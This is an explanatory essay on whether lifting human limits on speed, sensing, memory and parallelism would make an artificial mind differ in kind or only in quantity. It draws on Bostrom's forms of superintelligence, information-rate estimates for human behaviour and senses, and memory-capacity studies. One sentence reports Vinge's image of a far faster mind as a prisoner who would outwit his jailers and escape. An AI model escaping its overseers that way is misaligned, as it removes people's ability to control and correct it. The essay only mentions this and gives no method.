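# Sensing, memory, dimensionality and speed as limits on human and artificial intelligence

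## The question and the terms it needs

People take in information through a few senses, hold a handful of items in mind at once, and think with nerve cells that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Computers have different limits. Since at least the 1990s, writers on artificial intelligence have disagreed about whether a machine without these human limits would think thoughts that people cannot, or would do the same kinds of thinking as people, only faster and in greater quantity. Much of that argument concerns *superintelligence*, meaning a system that far outperforms people, including large groups of experts, across nearly all intellectual tasks.

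A mind just like a person's but running 10,000 times faster would get through 80,000 hours of thought in an eight-hour day, which is about nine years without a break, or forty years of office hours. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage about this speed-up from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes that such a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that if a friend dropped a teacup, the cup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. The teacup estimate is a little high, since a one-metre fall lasts just under half a second, which would seem like about an hour and a quarter. Is this mind more intelligent than the person it copies, or only quicker?

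Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arrive at the same multiple in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, published on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, a ratio of roughly ten million. They allow a thousand sequential transistor operations for each nerve impulse, which reduces the ratio to 10,000. They present this as what physics permits, and explicitly not as a prediction of how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would need.

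Three questions are often treated as one: which limits bind people, which limits bind machines, and whether lifting a limit changes what a mind can do or only how soon it finishes. Carlsmith (2021) covers all three in two paragraphs of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He lists constraints on the brain, including its cell count, energy supply, signal speed, memory, and input and output bandwidth, and notes that artificial systems need not share them. He then judges it "very likely" that systems without these constraints could reason and solve problems much better than people.

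That last step is an inference, which Carlsmith supports with the spread of ability among people and across species, and with machines that already beat people at particular tasks. This is decent evidence that human ability is not an upper limit, but much weaker evidence about which constraint matters. People differ a good deal in ability even though their neurons run at much the same speed, which is, if anything, evidence against speed as the explanation.

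### Bits, tokens and steps

A *bit* is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so ten bits are enough to pick one page out of 1,024. A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, and usually far fewer, because the preceding text makes the next token partly predictable. A *parameter* is one of the adjustable numbers in which a trained model stores what it has learned. The *context window* is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

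A language model is a program that predicts text. Software cuts the input into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer uses the model's parameters to mix in information from earlier tokens and transform the result. The stack outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the stack again to predict the next. The model stores information in its parameters and its context window. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve predictions over a very large body of text. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, so anything new has to be kept in the context window or in outside files that the software copies back into it.

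A *serial* step cannot start until the previous one has finished, as in long division. *Parallel* work splits into parts that separate workers can do at the same time, like marking a pile of exam papers. A language model reads a question largely in parallel and writes its answer serially, one token at a time. Many current models write pages of working before they answer, which gives them more serial steps.

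Extra workers help only with work that can be done in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a bit sooner than one.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Speed superintelligence* defines a *speed superintelligence* as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The mind with nine years in its working day is an example. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any current system. It does best on work that can be split into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. The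 companion entry *Quality superintelligence* defines a *quality superintelligence* as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

The speed and collective forms are easy to picture because people already know what it is to have more time or more colleagues, but quality is harder. The best-known attempt to convey it predates Bostrom's book and comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a human-equivalent mind on a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with a "strong" kind that he admitted he could not describe precisely. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight, which presumably it would not.

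The analogy shows that speed is not always enough, but it does not show that some possible machine would be to people as people are to dogs. People can read, take notes and follow a written procedure, which dogs cannot do, so people may have passed the only threshold that matters. Vinge also thought that even "weak" superhumanity could be dangerous. His example was a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and would surely find a way out after a few years of his own time.

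Bostrom has long leaned towards quality. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power and memory, though he granted that they are harder to predict. In the book, he adds that the three forms differ in what he calls direct reach, the tasks each is good at as it stands, but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time build the others. For example, a fast enough copy of a human researcher might be unable to think a certain thought but still design a machine that can.

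### Two lists of machine advantages

The same book lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over brains, five in hardware and five in software. The forecasting project AI Impacts has reprinted the list as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Twelve years after the book, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June and since revised, listed six. The table shows the two lists side by side.

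| Advantage | Bostrom's list, as AI Impacts reprints it | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | Neurons peak at about 200 Hz, a processor runs at about 2 GHz | More computing power speeds up serial work, parallel work or both |
| Internal signals | At most 120 metres a second in nerve fibres, the speed of light in optical links | No separate entry |
| Number of parts | Somewhat under 100 billion neurons, against machines the size of a warehouse | No separate entry |
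| Memory | People hold four or five chunks in mind; machines could hold far more | Much larger working memory; models already memorise large parts of the internet |
| Senses, reliability, lifespan | Millions of added sensors, no fatigue, no ageing | Models can take in several books in seconds |
| Editing | Developers can change software and test the result | No separate entry |
| Copying | As many exact copies as the hardware can run | Copies include the memory state, and operators can pause and restore them |
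| Shared goals | Identical copies avoid the conflicts of human groups | No separate entry |
| Shared learning | Copies could swap memories as data files | Copies can also share the raw learning signal |
| New mental modules | Dedicated machinery for fields such as engineering | No separate entry |
| Change of hardware | No separate entry | A system can move to a better computer, perhaps while running |

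Signal speed limits how large a mind can be while still working as one unit. If a signal must cross the system and return within ten milliseconds, the system can be at most about 60 centimetres across when signals travel at 120 metres a second, and about 1,500 kilometres across when they travel at the speed of light. The number of parts is a weaker guide to intelligence. Bostrom notes that human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains but only a fifth the size of sperm whale brains.

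Nearly every entry in the table describes a difference in quantity, such as speed, size or number of copies. Genewein and colleagues chose their entries because these properties grow with computing power in a way that brains cannot match, and they expect the gap to widen as computers improve. Bostrom's last entry looks most like a difference in kind. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation, yet people find it effortless and find school geometry hard, because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision and none for geometry. A mind with comparable machinery for programming or business strategy might immediately see answers that people have to work out.

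Memory is a less clear case. Bostrom warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's, but he suggests that a larger working memory might let a machine grasp at a glance relationships that people can only work out by slow calculation. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant replied that a sheet of paper already gives people much of this ability, though it is less well integrated with the rest of their thinking. People disagree about how much that integration matters.

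### How high the bar is, and what stays out of reach

Definitions of superintelligence have become more demanding. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do badly at things any person can do, such as holding a conversation in real time. Genewein and colleagues count millions of cooperating copies as a single system, and require it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Without the 2010 limit, people could meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer.

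The mind from the opening example comes close to meeting this definition. Over ten years it would have 100,000 years of thinking time, as much as ten thousand people have in a decade. It would need to learn every specialism in turn, but it would have time to do so and would not have to coordinate with colleagues. So a system might come this close even if it had no better ideas per hour than one able person. The term "superintelligent" therefore does not distinguish a system that thinks better from one that has only done more thinking.

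The DeepMind report also lists limits that would still apply to such a system. The speed of light caps how fast signals can travel, Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, Bremermann's limit caps the rate of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite region with finite energy can hold. A drug trial or an economy runs at its own pace unless someone can simulate it precisely enough. Building things takes time and energy, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically impossible to make. Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement also restrict what anyone can predict or control.

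The last two limits are mathematical. Complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, and for some problems it appears to grow so fast that no computer could finish the large cases. The other limit comes from logic. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and by the undecidability of the halting problem, no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. These limits are less restrictive than they sound. Many complexity results concern the worst case, and approximate methods often do well on easier cases.

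All six limits apply to people too, so they don't show how far a machine could surpass people before reaching those limits. Genewein and colleagues concede a similar point. We also can't tell from the list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### A test for a difference in kind

The phrase "qualitatively much more intelligent" restates the idea of quality without explaining how to recognise it. The summary of Bostrom in *Superintelligence 5* is more useful because it refers to tasks that people cannot do in practice. This suggests a working test, in which a machine's ability differs in kind from human ability if no practical amount of extra time, paper or helpers would give people that ability. Extra time makes up for slow thinking, paper for a small memory, and helpers for having only one brain. The helpers must be human, because if people could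 use the machine, they could do whatever it does, and no ability would count as different in kind.

By this test, the mind that fits nine years into its working day is only quicker, since a person could do the same work in nine years. At a million times human speed, the working day is equivalent to about nine centuries. Nobody lives that long, but a line of scholars with good records might do the same work, provided each can continue where the last one stopped. If the work depends on an understanding that one scholar cannot pass on to the next, a large enough difference in speed starts to look like a difference in kind.

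A two-gigahertz processor gets through about seven trillion steps in an hour. A person doing one step a second would need about 230,000 years. A million people could finish in twelve weeks if the steps can run in parallel, but they would be no help with serial work, where each step needs the result of the one before. By this test, an ordinary computer already has an ability that people lack. Anyone who holds that a person with unlimited paper and time could carry out every computation a machine can will answer, fairly, that this is still only a difference in speed, though one too large to make up with patience. But people do not have unlimited time, which is why the test includes the word "practicable".

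## How much people and machines can sense

Bostrom's list of machine advantages includes millions of added sensors. More sensors help only a mind that can use what they deliver, and people seem to use very little of what their senses deliver. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that about a billion bits per second reach the human senses, while the information throughput of human behaviour is about ten bits per second. *Information throughput* means the bits per second that shape what a person or machine does. Zheng and Meister mostly took their data from other people's measurements, some more than seventy years old, and converted them to a common unit.

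### Ten bits per second

To express a behaviour in bits, we need to know which actions a person could have taken and how likely each one was. The standard measure is *entropy*, from Claude Shannon's information theory. If the possible next actions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …) bits.

For 27 equally likely symbols (the letters and a space), the entropy is about 4.8 bits per character. English is much more predictable. Suppose the next letter is "e" with probability 0.8 and one of two other letters with probability 0.1 each. The entropy is then about 0.9 bits, because a reader would usually guess right. Ordinary English averages roughly one bit per character.

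An advanced typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, which gives

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Treating all the keys as equally likely would have given nearly 50 bits per second. Zheng and Meister reject that figure because typists slow down sharply when typing random letters, so typists must normally rely on the predictability of English. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which also works out to ten bits.

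Human information rates are low even in tasks that don't depend on the fingers. A comfortable speed for spoken narration is 160 words a minute, which is only 13 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube almost without moving, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a recent record holder inspected his for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. Memory contests give similar rates. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards (226 bits) in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits per second, and another recalled 1,467 binary digits after five minutes of study, or about 5 bits per second.

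"Ten" is an order of magnitude, and individual results vary quite a lot, though even the highest is tiny compared with a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second in simple choice experiments to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. It gives 39 for speech and 13 for listening to English, which can't both be right if listeners keep up with speakers. These two figures probably differ because estimates of entropy depend on how much context the estimator takes into account. A recent experiment, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, found 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for people using an ordinary mouse.

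### A billion bits per second

The larger figure comes from the eye. Each human cone, the type of light-sensitive cell people use for colour and fine detail, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about six million cones, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this down to a billion, divide by ten, and call the result of 100 million the "sifting number". They suggest that it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

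Much of the filtering happens in the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each able to fire about 50 times a second under strong stimulation. At two bits per impulse, the nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, a sixteenth of what the cones can send. The two-bit figure is uncertain. The model in *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* predicts about 3.6 bits per impulse, close to an earlier measurement, but using that number would less than double the total.

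More seriously, the two figures use different standards. The typing figure excludes everything a reader could have predicted. The cone figure is a capacity, found by multiplying one cell's rate by six million. That calculation assumes every cell carries different information, but neighbouring cones mostly receive nearly the same light.

*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) calculates that one frame of high-definition video contains 49.8 million raw bits. At thirty frames a second, that is 1.5 billion bits per second, almost the same as the rate for the cones of one eye. Standard compression reduces this to about 8 million bits per second, or 267,000 per frame, and most viewers notice no difference. If the scene in front of a person compresses about as well as a film, more than 99 per cent of the original gap was repetition, and the sifting number falls from 100 million to around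 800,000, which is still a very large number to explain.

People tend to feel that they take in far more than this. According to Zheng and Meister, they feel this way because any part of a scene looks sharp when they look at it. As a test, which works on this page, they suggest fixing your eyes on one letter and counting how many letters you can recognise on either side.

### What the ten bits leave out

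Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would make the bit rate "vastly higher", though he called the case "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. The disagreement is therefore narrower than suggested by the title of the reply he and a colleague, Pruszynski, published in *Nature Neuroscience* the following year, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, cites the reply as an example of how badly some researchers took the estimate.

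Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, has made a rough estimate of this higher rate. It counts 14 major groups of joints, allows each one ten positions, and samples them ten times a second. Describing the body's posture then takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. Like the cone figure, this estimate wrongly assumes independence, since a person's knees, hips and ankles mostly move together. It is better read as a rough ceiling for posture described that coarsely than as a measurement.

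A more basic issue is what counts as a separate action. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard a typist strikes a key because it doesn't change the text, but how hard a pianist strikes a key does change the music. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) similarly argues that a skilled Rubik's cube solver makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn, and that each choice sets off finely timed movements of many muscles, guided by trained reflexes and touch. On this reading, ten bits per second is the rate at which people choose what to do next, and the body and lower nervous system handle most of the detail.

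Jiang considers it an open empirical question whether people think faster than their bodies can express, because existing estimates come from people acting through ordinary bodies on fixed tasks. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, which neural engineering may be unable to bypass. The cube and card results favour Zador's view, since people barely need to move while studying the cube or the pack. But tests of this kind measure only what someone can remember and report afterwards, so they would miss any thought that left no reportable trace.

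### Wider channels into and out of the brain

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he thinks people have "a bandwidth problem" and cannot communicate fast enough through their fingers. If Zheng and Meister are right, a healthy person with a perfect implant would still communicate at about ten bits per second, a rate that a telephone already allows.

Existing devices do not contradict them. One implant decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decodes attempted speech at 62 words a minute, about half the typist's rate. In the pointing experiment, the Brainfingers interface managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, less than a tenth of the mouse's rate. Even these rates help a great deal if someone cannot move or speak. Jiang expects further gains from better decoding and from software that predicts the intended word, but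 thinks the gains will get smaller. An implant may pick up a word that the user was only considering, or was actively suppressing, so the user still has to confirm what they meant, which they can do only at human speed.

Sending more information into the brain is no easier. As of 2024, according to Zheng and Meister, all patients with implants that stimulate the retina from a camera were still legally blind, after decades of work on the technology. They recommend having a computer describe the scene aloud instead, naming the people and objects and saying where they are. A spoken description carries perhaps 13 bits per second, and the user can act on nearly all of them. The results for these devices don't show that a better implant must fail, but they do show that a person gains little from a large flow of data in a form the brain cannot use.

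### What machines can sense

People see light at wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres and hear sounds up to about 20,000 hertz. Instruments detect radio waves, infrared, X-rays, ultrasound, magnetic fields and traces of odourless gases, and a machine can take any of these signals as direct input. But people built the instruments and already read the signals as pictures and numbers, so detecting infrared does not meet the test for a difference in kind.

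Reading very many sensors at once comes closer to being something only a machine can do. Ten thousand people could watch ten thousand gauges, but if the right response depends on a pattern across all the gauges, they would have to tell one another what they see, at about 13 bits per second per speaker. They could find the pattern if they had a month. If it lasts only half a second, no number of people would be enough, but a computer connected to all the gauges could find it.

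Genewein and colleagues note that the form and scale of an AI system's interfaces with the world will matter greatly, alongside computing power. They leave interfaces and robotics out of their forecasts, which is a reasonable way to keep a report manageable. As a result, readers can infer little from the projections of computing power about what a future system will be able to observe.

A book of 100,000 words has about 500,000 characters, or 500,000 bits at one bit per character. At the reading rates in Zheng and Meister's table, a person takes three to five hours to read it. Language models can take in several books in seconds. At three books in ten seconds, the rate is 150,000 bits per second, more than 3,000 times that of a fast reader.

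That is the rate of intake, but the typist's rate should be compared with the model's output. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, at four characters per token and one bit per character, produces about 400 bits per second, forty times as much as the typist. The gap between model and person is therefore much wider in reading than in writing. If the user asked a yes-or-no question about the three books, the model took in one and a half million bits to produce an answer that counts as one bit by the standard that gave people ten bits per second.

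Models also receive much less video than a camera records. Compression removes most of the raw data but little useful information. Software then often passes the model only a sample of the frames. At one frame per second, the model misses 29 of every 30 frames in a video recorded at 30 frames per second. This hardly matters for a recorded lecture, but a tennis serve can happen entirely between two samples. People discard far more than this, but they do it by moving their eyes, and they can look again at whatever turns out to be important. Sampling at a fixed rate discards frames before the question is known. Engineers can partly fix this by letting the model request more frames from the parts of the video it needs.

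### A child's eyes and a model's reading

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped invent the neural networks used in image recognition, thinks that text contains too little information to produce human-level intelligence. He argues that a child takes in more data through its eyes in its first few years than a large language model gets from all of its training text.

Zheng and Meister's figures allow a version of this calculation. A child who is awake for eleven hours a day has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, by its fourth birthday. In that time, two optic nerves at 100 million bits per second each would have carried about 1,400 terabytes. If the model receives ten trillion tokens of text, at four characters each, that is about 40 terabytes, so the child has received 36 times as much data. The table repeats the comparison with two other ways of counting.

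| Way of counting | Child's vision over four years | Ten trillion tokens of text | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve capacity against plain text files | 1,400 terabytes | 40 terabytes | Vision, 36 times |
| Both compressed: video at 8 million bits per second, text at 1 bit per character | 58 terabytes | 5 terabytes | Vision, about 12 times |
| Ten bits per second for the child, compressed text for the model | 72 megabytes | 5 terabytes | Text, about 70,000 times |

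Counting bits at the cones instead of the optic nerve would have put the child ahead by a factor of nearly 600. The result can change by a factor of tens of millions, and even reverse, depending on where one counts, so the comparison is weak evidence about what intelligence requires.

The comparison in the last row is unfair to the child. It assumes that a child learns only from what it could report or act on at the time, but it counts all of the model's training text, even though no model retains all of it. Zheng and Meister defend the first assumption with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to a world in which the orientations of edges spanned only about 40 of the possible 180 degrees. Learning that fact perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits. Other simple statistics of natural images, such as their range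 of colours, take only a few bits more, because they are much the same everywhere in the visual field.

This works for edges and colours, which are among the simplest regularities in vision. It must take many more bits to learn how water pours, how a face changes when someone is annoyed, or what happens to a tower of blocks when one is pulled from the middle, and the kitten calculation puts no limit on that number. LeCun's supporters can also argue that repetition in the visual stream is useful. A learner that tries to predict the next moment of a scene gets constant practice, which is possible only because the scene is partly predictable.

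Children who are born blind are better evidence than either calculation. They receive none of those 1,400 terabytes, yet they still learn to talk and reason, so the volume of visual data can't be what separates people from language models. Blind children also handle objects, move about and hear what happens when they drop things, so LeCun could still be right in his broader suspicion that a mind needs some contact with the physical world. If he is, a fairly low rate of sensory data seems to be enough.

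### When another sensor helps

A carbon monoxide alarm delivers almost no data, and for years it indicates only that nothing is wrong. But humans can't sense the gas, so when the alarm sounds, that one bit is more useful than any number of extra cameras in the room.

Information theory has a way to express this. Let Y be the right answer or action in some task, A everything the system already senses or knows, and B the reading from a new sensor. The new sensor is worth

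H(Y | A) − H(Y | A, B) bits,

which is the uncertainty about Y that remains when the system has only A, minus the uncertainty that remains when it has B as well. The size of B does not appear in the formula. A high-definition camera whose picture the system could have worked out from its existing cameras is worth nothing, and so is a camera pointed at something irrelevant to the task.

Extra copies of the same sensor help only by averaging out noise. If n thermometers measure a room's temperature with independent errors, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the error takes four times as many thermometers. In the standard model of such errors, each halving adds about one bit of information. A million thermometers would give only about ten more bits per reading than one, and fewer if they all share a fault.

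Occasionally a sensor that looks redundant is essential. A random-dot stereogram is a pair of nearly identical images that each look like noise. When each eye sees one of them, a shape appears in depth because the brain compares the small shifts between the two patterns. Neither image contains any information about the shape by itself, so someone who tested one eye at a time would conclude that both eyes were useless for this task.

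The formula also separates two claims about giving a language model images. The first is that the model can then answer questions about a particular photograph, which is plainly true, since the training text contains no description of a picture that someone took this morning. The second is that learning from images makes a model better at tasks that involve only words, which is far less obvious. People have written down the colour of bananas many thousands of times, so photographs of bananas would add little. They have written much less about how a loose knot looks just before it slips, or how far a full cup can tilt, and images or video could fill those gaps. A fair test would train two models on the same text with the same computing budget, give only one of them pictures as well, and compare them on questions in words alone. If the budgets differed, the model with pictures might do better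 simply because it trained for longer.

The formula leaves out the attention that an added sensor can demand from a person. People can act on only about ten bits per second, so they have to take attention away from one thing to give it to another, and a dashboard with forty dials can leave a driver worse informed than one with four. The carbon monoxide alarm avoids this problem by staying silent nearly all the time. A machine also has to divide its computing power among its inputs, but its owner can buy more computing power.

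## How much people and machines can remember

A person who can act on only ten bits per second can still write a novel, because memory lets each second's work build on what came before. People have two kinds of memory with very different limits. *Working memory* is what a mind or model can hold and use at one moment, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. Long-term memory lasts for days or decades. In a language model, the context window, which holds the text being processed, roughly corresponds to working memory, and the parameters, which store what the model learned in training, roughly correspond to long-term memory.

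### Seven items or four chunks

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller gathered evidence that people can repeat back about seven items after hearing them once. The number of bits they can repeat varies with the material. They can repeat about nine binary digits, which carry nine bits, or about five words drawn at random from a list of a thousand, which carry about fifty bits. The limit seems to apply to *chunks*, groups that a person already knows as single units. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four chunks to a young child but one chunk to someone who recognises 1945 as the year the Second World War ended.

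Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treats Miller's seven as a rough estimate and puts the real limit at about four chunks. People reach seven because they group items and silently repeat them. To count chunks, experimenters have to prevent both. They can ask people to say an irrelevant word over and over, which stops them from silently repeating the items, or read out a list that ends without warning, so that people can't plan how to group it.

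Another method uses pictures. The experimenter flashes up N coloured squares, hides them, then shows one again and asks whether its colour has changed. If the person is holding K of the squares in mind, the chance that the tested square is among them is K/N, and the person then answers correctly. Otherwise the person guesses "changed" with some probability g. The rates of correct detections (H) and false alarms (F) are then

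H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g and F = (1 − K/N)g.

The number of squares a person remembers can be estimated as K = N(H − F), where N is the number shown, H is the share of changes the person catches, and F is how often they report a change when there was none. Subtracting F corrects for guessing. Someone who sees eight squares, catches 60 per cent of the changes and wrongly reports a change 10 per cent of the time remembers 8 × 0.5 = 4 squares. The formula assumes that people remember each square either perfectly or not at all. Some psychologists think people instead spread a limited amount of precision over everything they saw, in which case four summarises their performance but doesn't count separate memory slots.

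### What practice and paper add

In an experiment from around 1980, a student raised his digit span from 7 to 80 with about 250 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and learned to read groups of digits as running times, so 3492 became a very fast mile. He stored these groups in long-term memory along with a *retrieval structure*, a memorised plan for recalling them in order. When the experimenters switched from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six. Richman (1995) later reproduced another expert's digit recall in a computer model by adding a learned retrieval structure to an older theory based on chunks.

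*One Minute Every Moment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers how much one chunk can contain, starting with Andrea Muzii, a memory athlete who memorised a 630-digit number in five minutes. That is about 2,000 bits, or nearly 300 bits for each of seven chunks. One reader replied that a feat like this mixes working memory with long-term memory, which is probably right, since the student's 80 digits depended on the same mixture. A chunk can be very large, but most of it is in long-term memory, and working memory may hold little more than a cue for retrieving it.

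Writing things down also reduces how much a person has to hold in mind. Someone multiplying two six-digit numbers by hand needs to remember only a couple of digits and a carry at any moment, because the rest is on the page. But memory still limits how much a person can combine at once, and therefore how many interacting variables they can follow.

### A billion bits

Long-term memory has no obvious limit of this kind. In the passage that AI Impacts reprinted, Bostrom says it is unclear whether anyone fills their long-term memory in a lifetime, because people accumulate information so slowly.

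Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated the total amount people remember from measured rates of learning and forgetting, a method Merkle (1988) describes in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. In experiments by Landauer and others, people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music. Minutes or days later, they took tests, often true-or-false or multiple-choice, which can detect even a vague memory. Landauer used the scores of people who had never seen the material to allow for good guessing. For example, if readers can pick a missing word from eight plausible candidates and other people can only guess, the readers have remembered three bits about that word. He then divided the amount remembered by the study time.

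People retained about two bits per second, whatever the material, which is about a fifth of the rate at which they can act on information. Someone awake for sixteen hours a day has about 1.5 billion waking seconds in seventy years. At two bits per second, they would store about three billion bits if they forgot nothing. Landauer's estimates were about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, and Merkle thinks they are accurate only to within a factor of ten. People in the experiments were attending to the material, so the rate in everyday life may well be lower.

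Earlier estimates were far higher. Merkle mentions an estimate of 10²⁰ bits by John von Neumann, who counted every nerve impulse in a lifetime, including those that leave no trace. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) report in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* that Alan Turing gave a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits and favoured the lower end.

### A quadrillion bits

Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called *synapses*, and learning changes the strength of these synapses. If we knew how many different strengths a synapse can have, we could work out how many bits it stores and multiply by the number of synapses to estimate how much the brain can store. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) measured synapses in the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming new memories. They looked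 for places where one nerve fibre connects twice to the same branch of another cell. The two synapses have had the same history of signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the cells set their strength.

Bartol and colleagues found 17 usable pairs of synapses in three rats. They measured the size of each synapse, which closely tracks its strength. Sizes within a pair typically varied by about 8 per cent of the average, while the largest synapse in the sample was 60 times the size of the smallest. They counted 26 distinguishable levels in that range, each about 17 per cent larger than the one below (1.17²⁶ is about 60). Choosing one of 26 levels takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits.

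At that spacing, an ideal observer would assign a synapse to the right one of two neighbouring levels only 69 per cent of the time, so the recoverable information is somewhat less than 4.7 bits. But better measurements might reveal finer levels, which is why Bartol and colleagues call 26 levels a minimum.

A cell can't determine a synapse's strength this precisely from one signal, because the synapse often fails to release its chemical messenger. If the synapse releases it with probability p, averaging the noise down to 8.3 per cent takes about (1 − p)/(p × 0.083²) impulses. For a synapse that releases it one time in ten, that is about 1,300 impulses, or 22 minutes at one per second.

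Trazzi and Yampolskiy multiply 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each to get 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain could hold about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes, which is more than two million times Landauer's estimate. Merkle cites synapse counts from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, which would put the ratio between about 50,000 and 5 million.

### Why the two estimates are so far apart

The estimates measure different things, a distinction Landauer made in the title of a 1988 follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. His tests covered facts, pictures and sounds but, as Merkle points out, not skills such as riding a bicycle. Skills must take up some of the missing storage, but they are unlikely to take up all of it, because a person would then need to store a million times more about movement than about everything they have read,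 seen and heard.

The synapse total is also an upper limit on useful memory, because it counts everything an observer could read by inspecting every synapse, while a brain has to retrieve memories through its own noisy signals. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* therefore separates this total from the amount a network can store and "safely retrieve", and measures that amount. New memories also automatically overwrite older ones when synapses have a limited number of strengths, as Barrett and van Rossum (2008) explain in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*.

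Synapses do the brain's calculations as well as store its memories, so the brain may need a thousand synapses to make one fact available to a thousand different calculations. Landauer similarly suggested that people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because they have far more hardware than they need to store the facts.

Nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes. In Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, the psychologist Paul Reber said that scientists still don't know how to relate the strength of synapses to processes as complex as memory. Landauer's number is a better guide to what people can report than the synapse count, which is more useful for estimating what someone might need to copy a brain.

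Raw storage to match even the larger figure, 10¹⁵ bits, is cheap. At five cents a gigabyte, the 2017 price that Trazzi and Yampolskiy use, the disks would have cost about $6,000. They give $50,000, apparently because they counted each bit as a byte.

### What a model's parameters hold

Researchers can test directly how much a language model can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences contain no grammar or facts to generalise from, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the trained model's predictions to encode the same sequences.

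The amount that the models memorised rose as researchers added training sequences, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not add to what the models could memorise. At about 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. The largest models in these capacity tests had about 20 million parameters, so this total assumes that the rate stays the same in a model 50,000 times larger.

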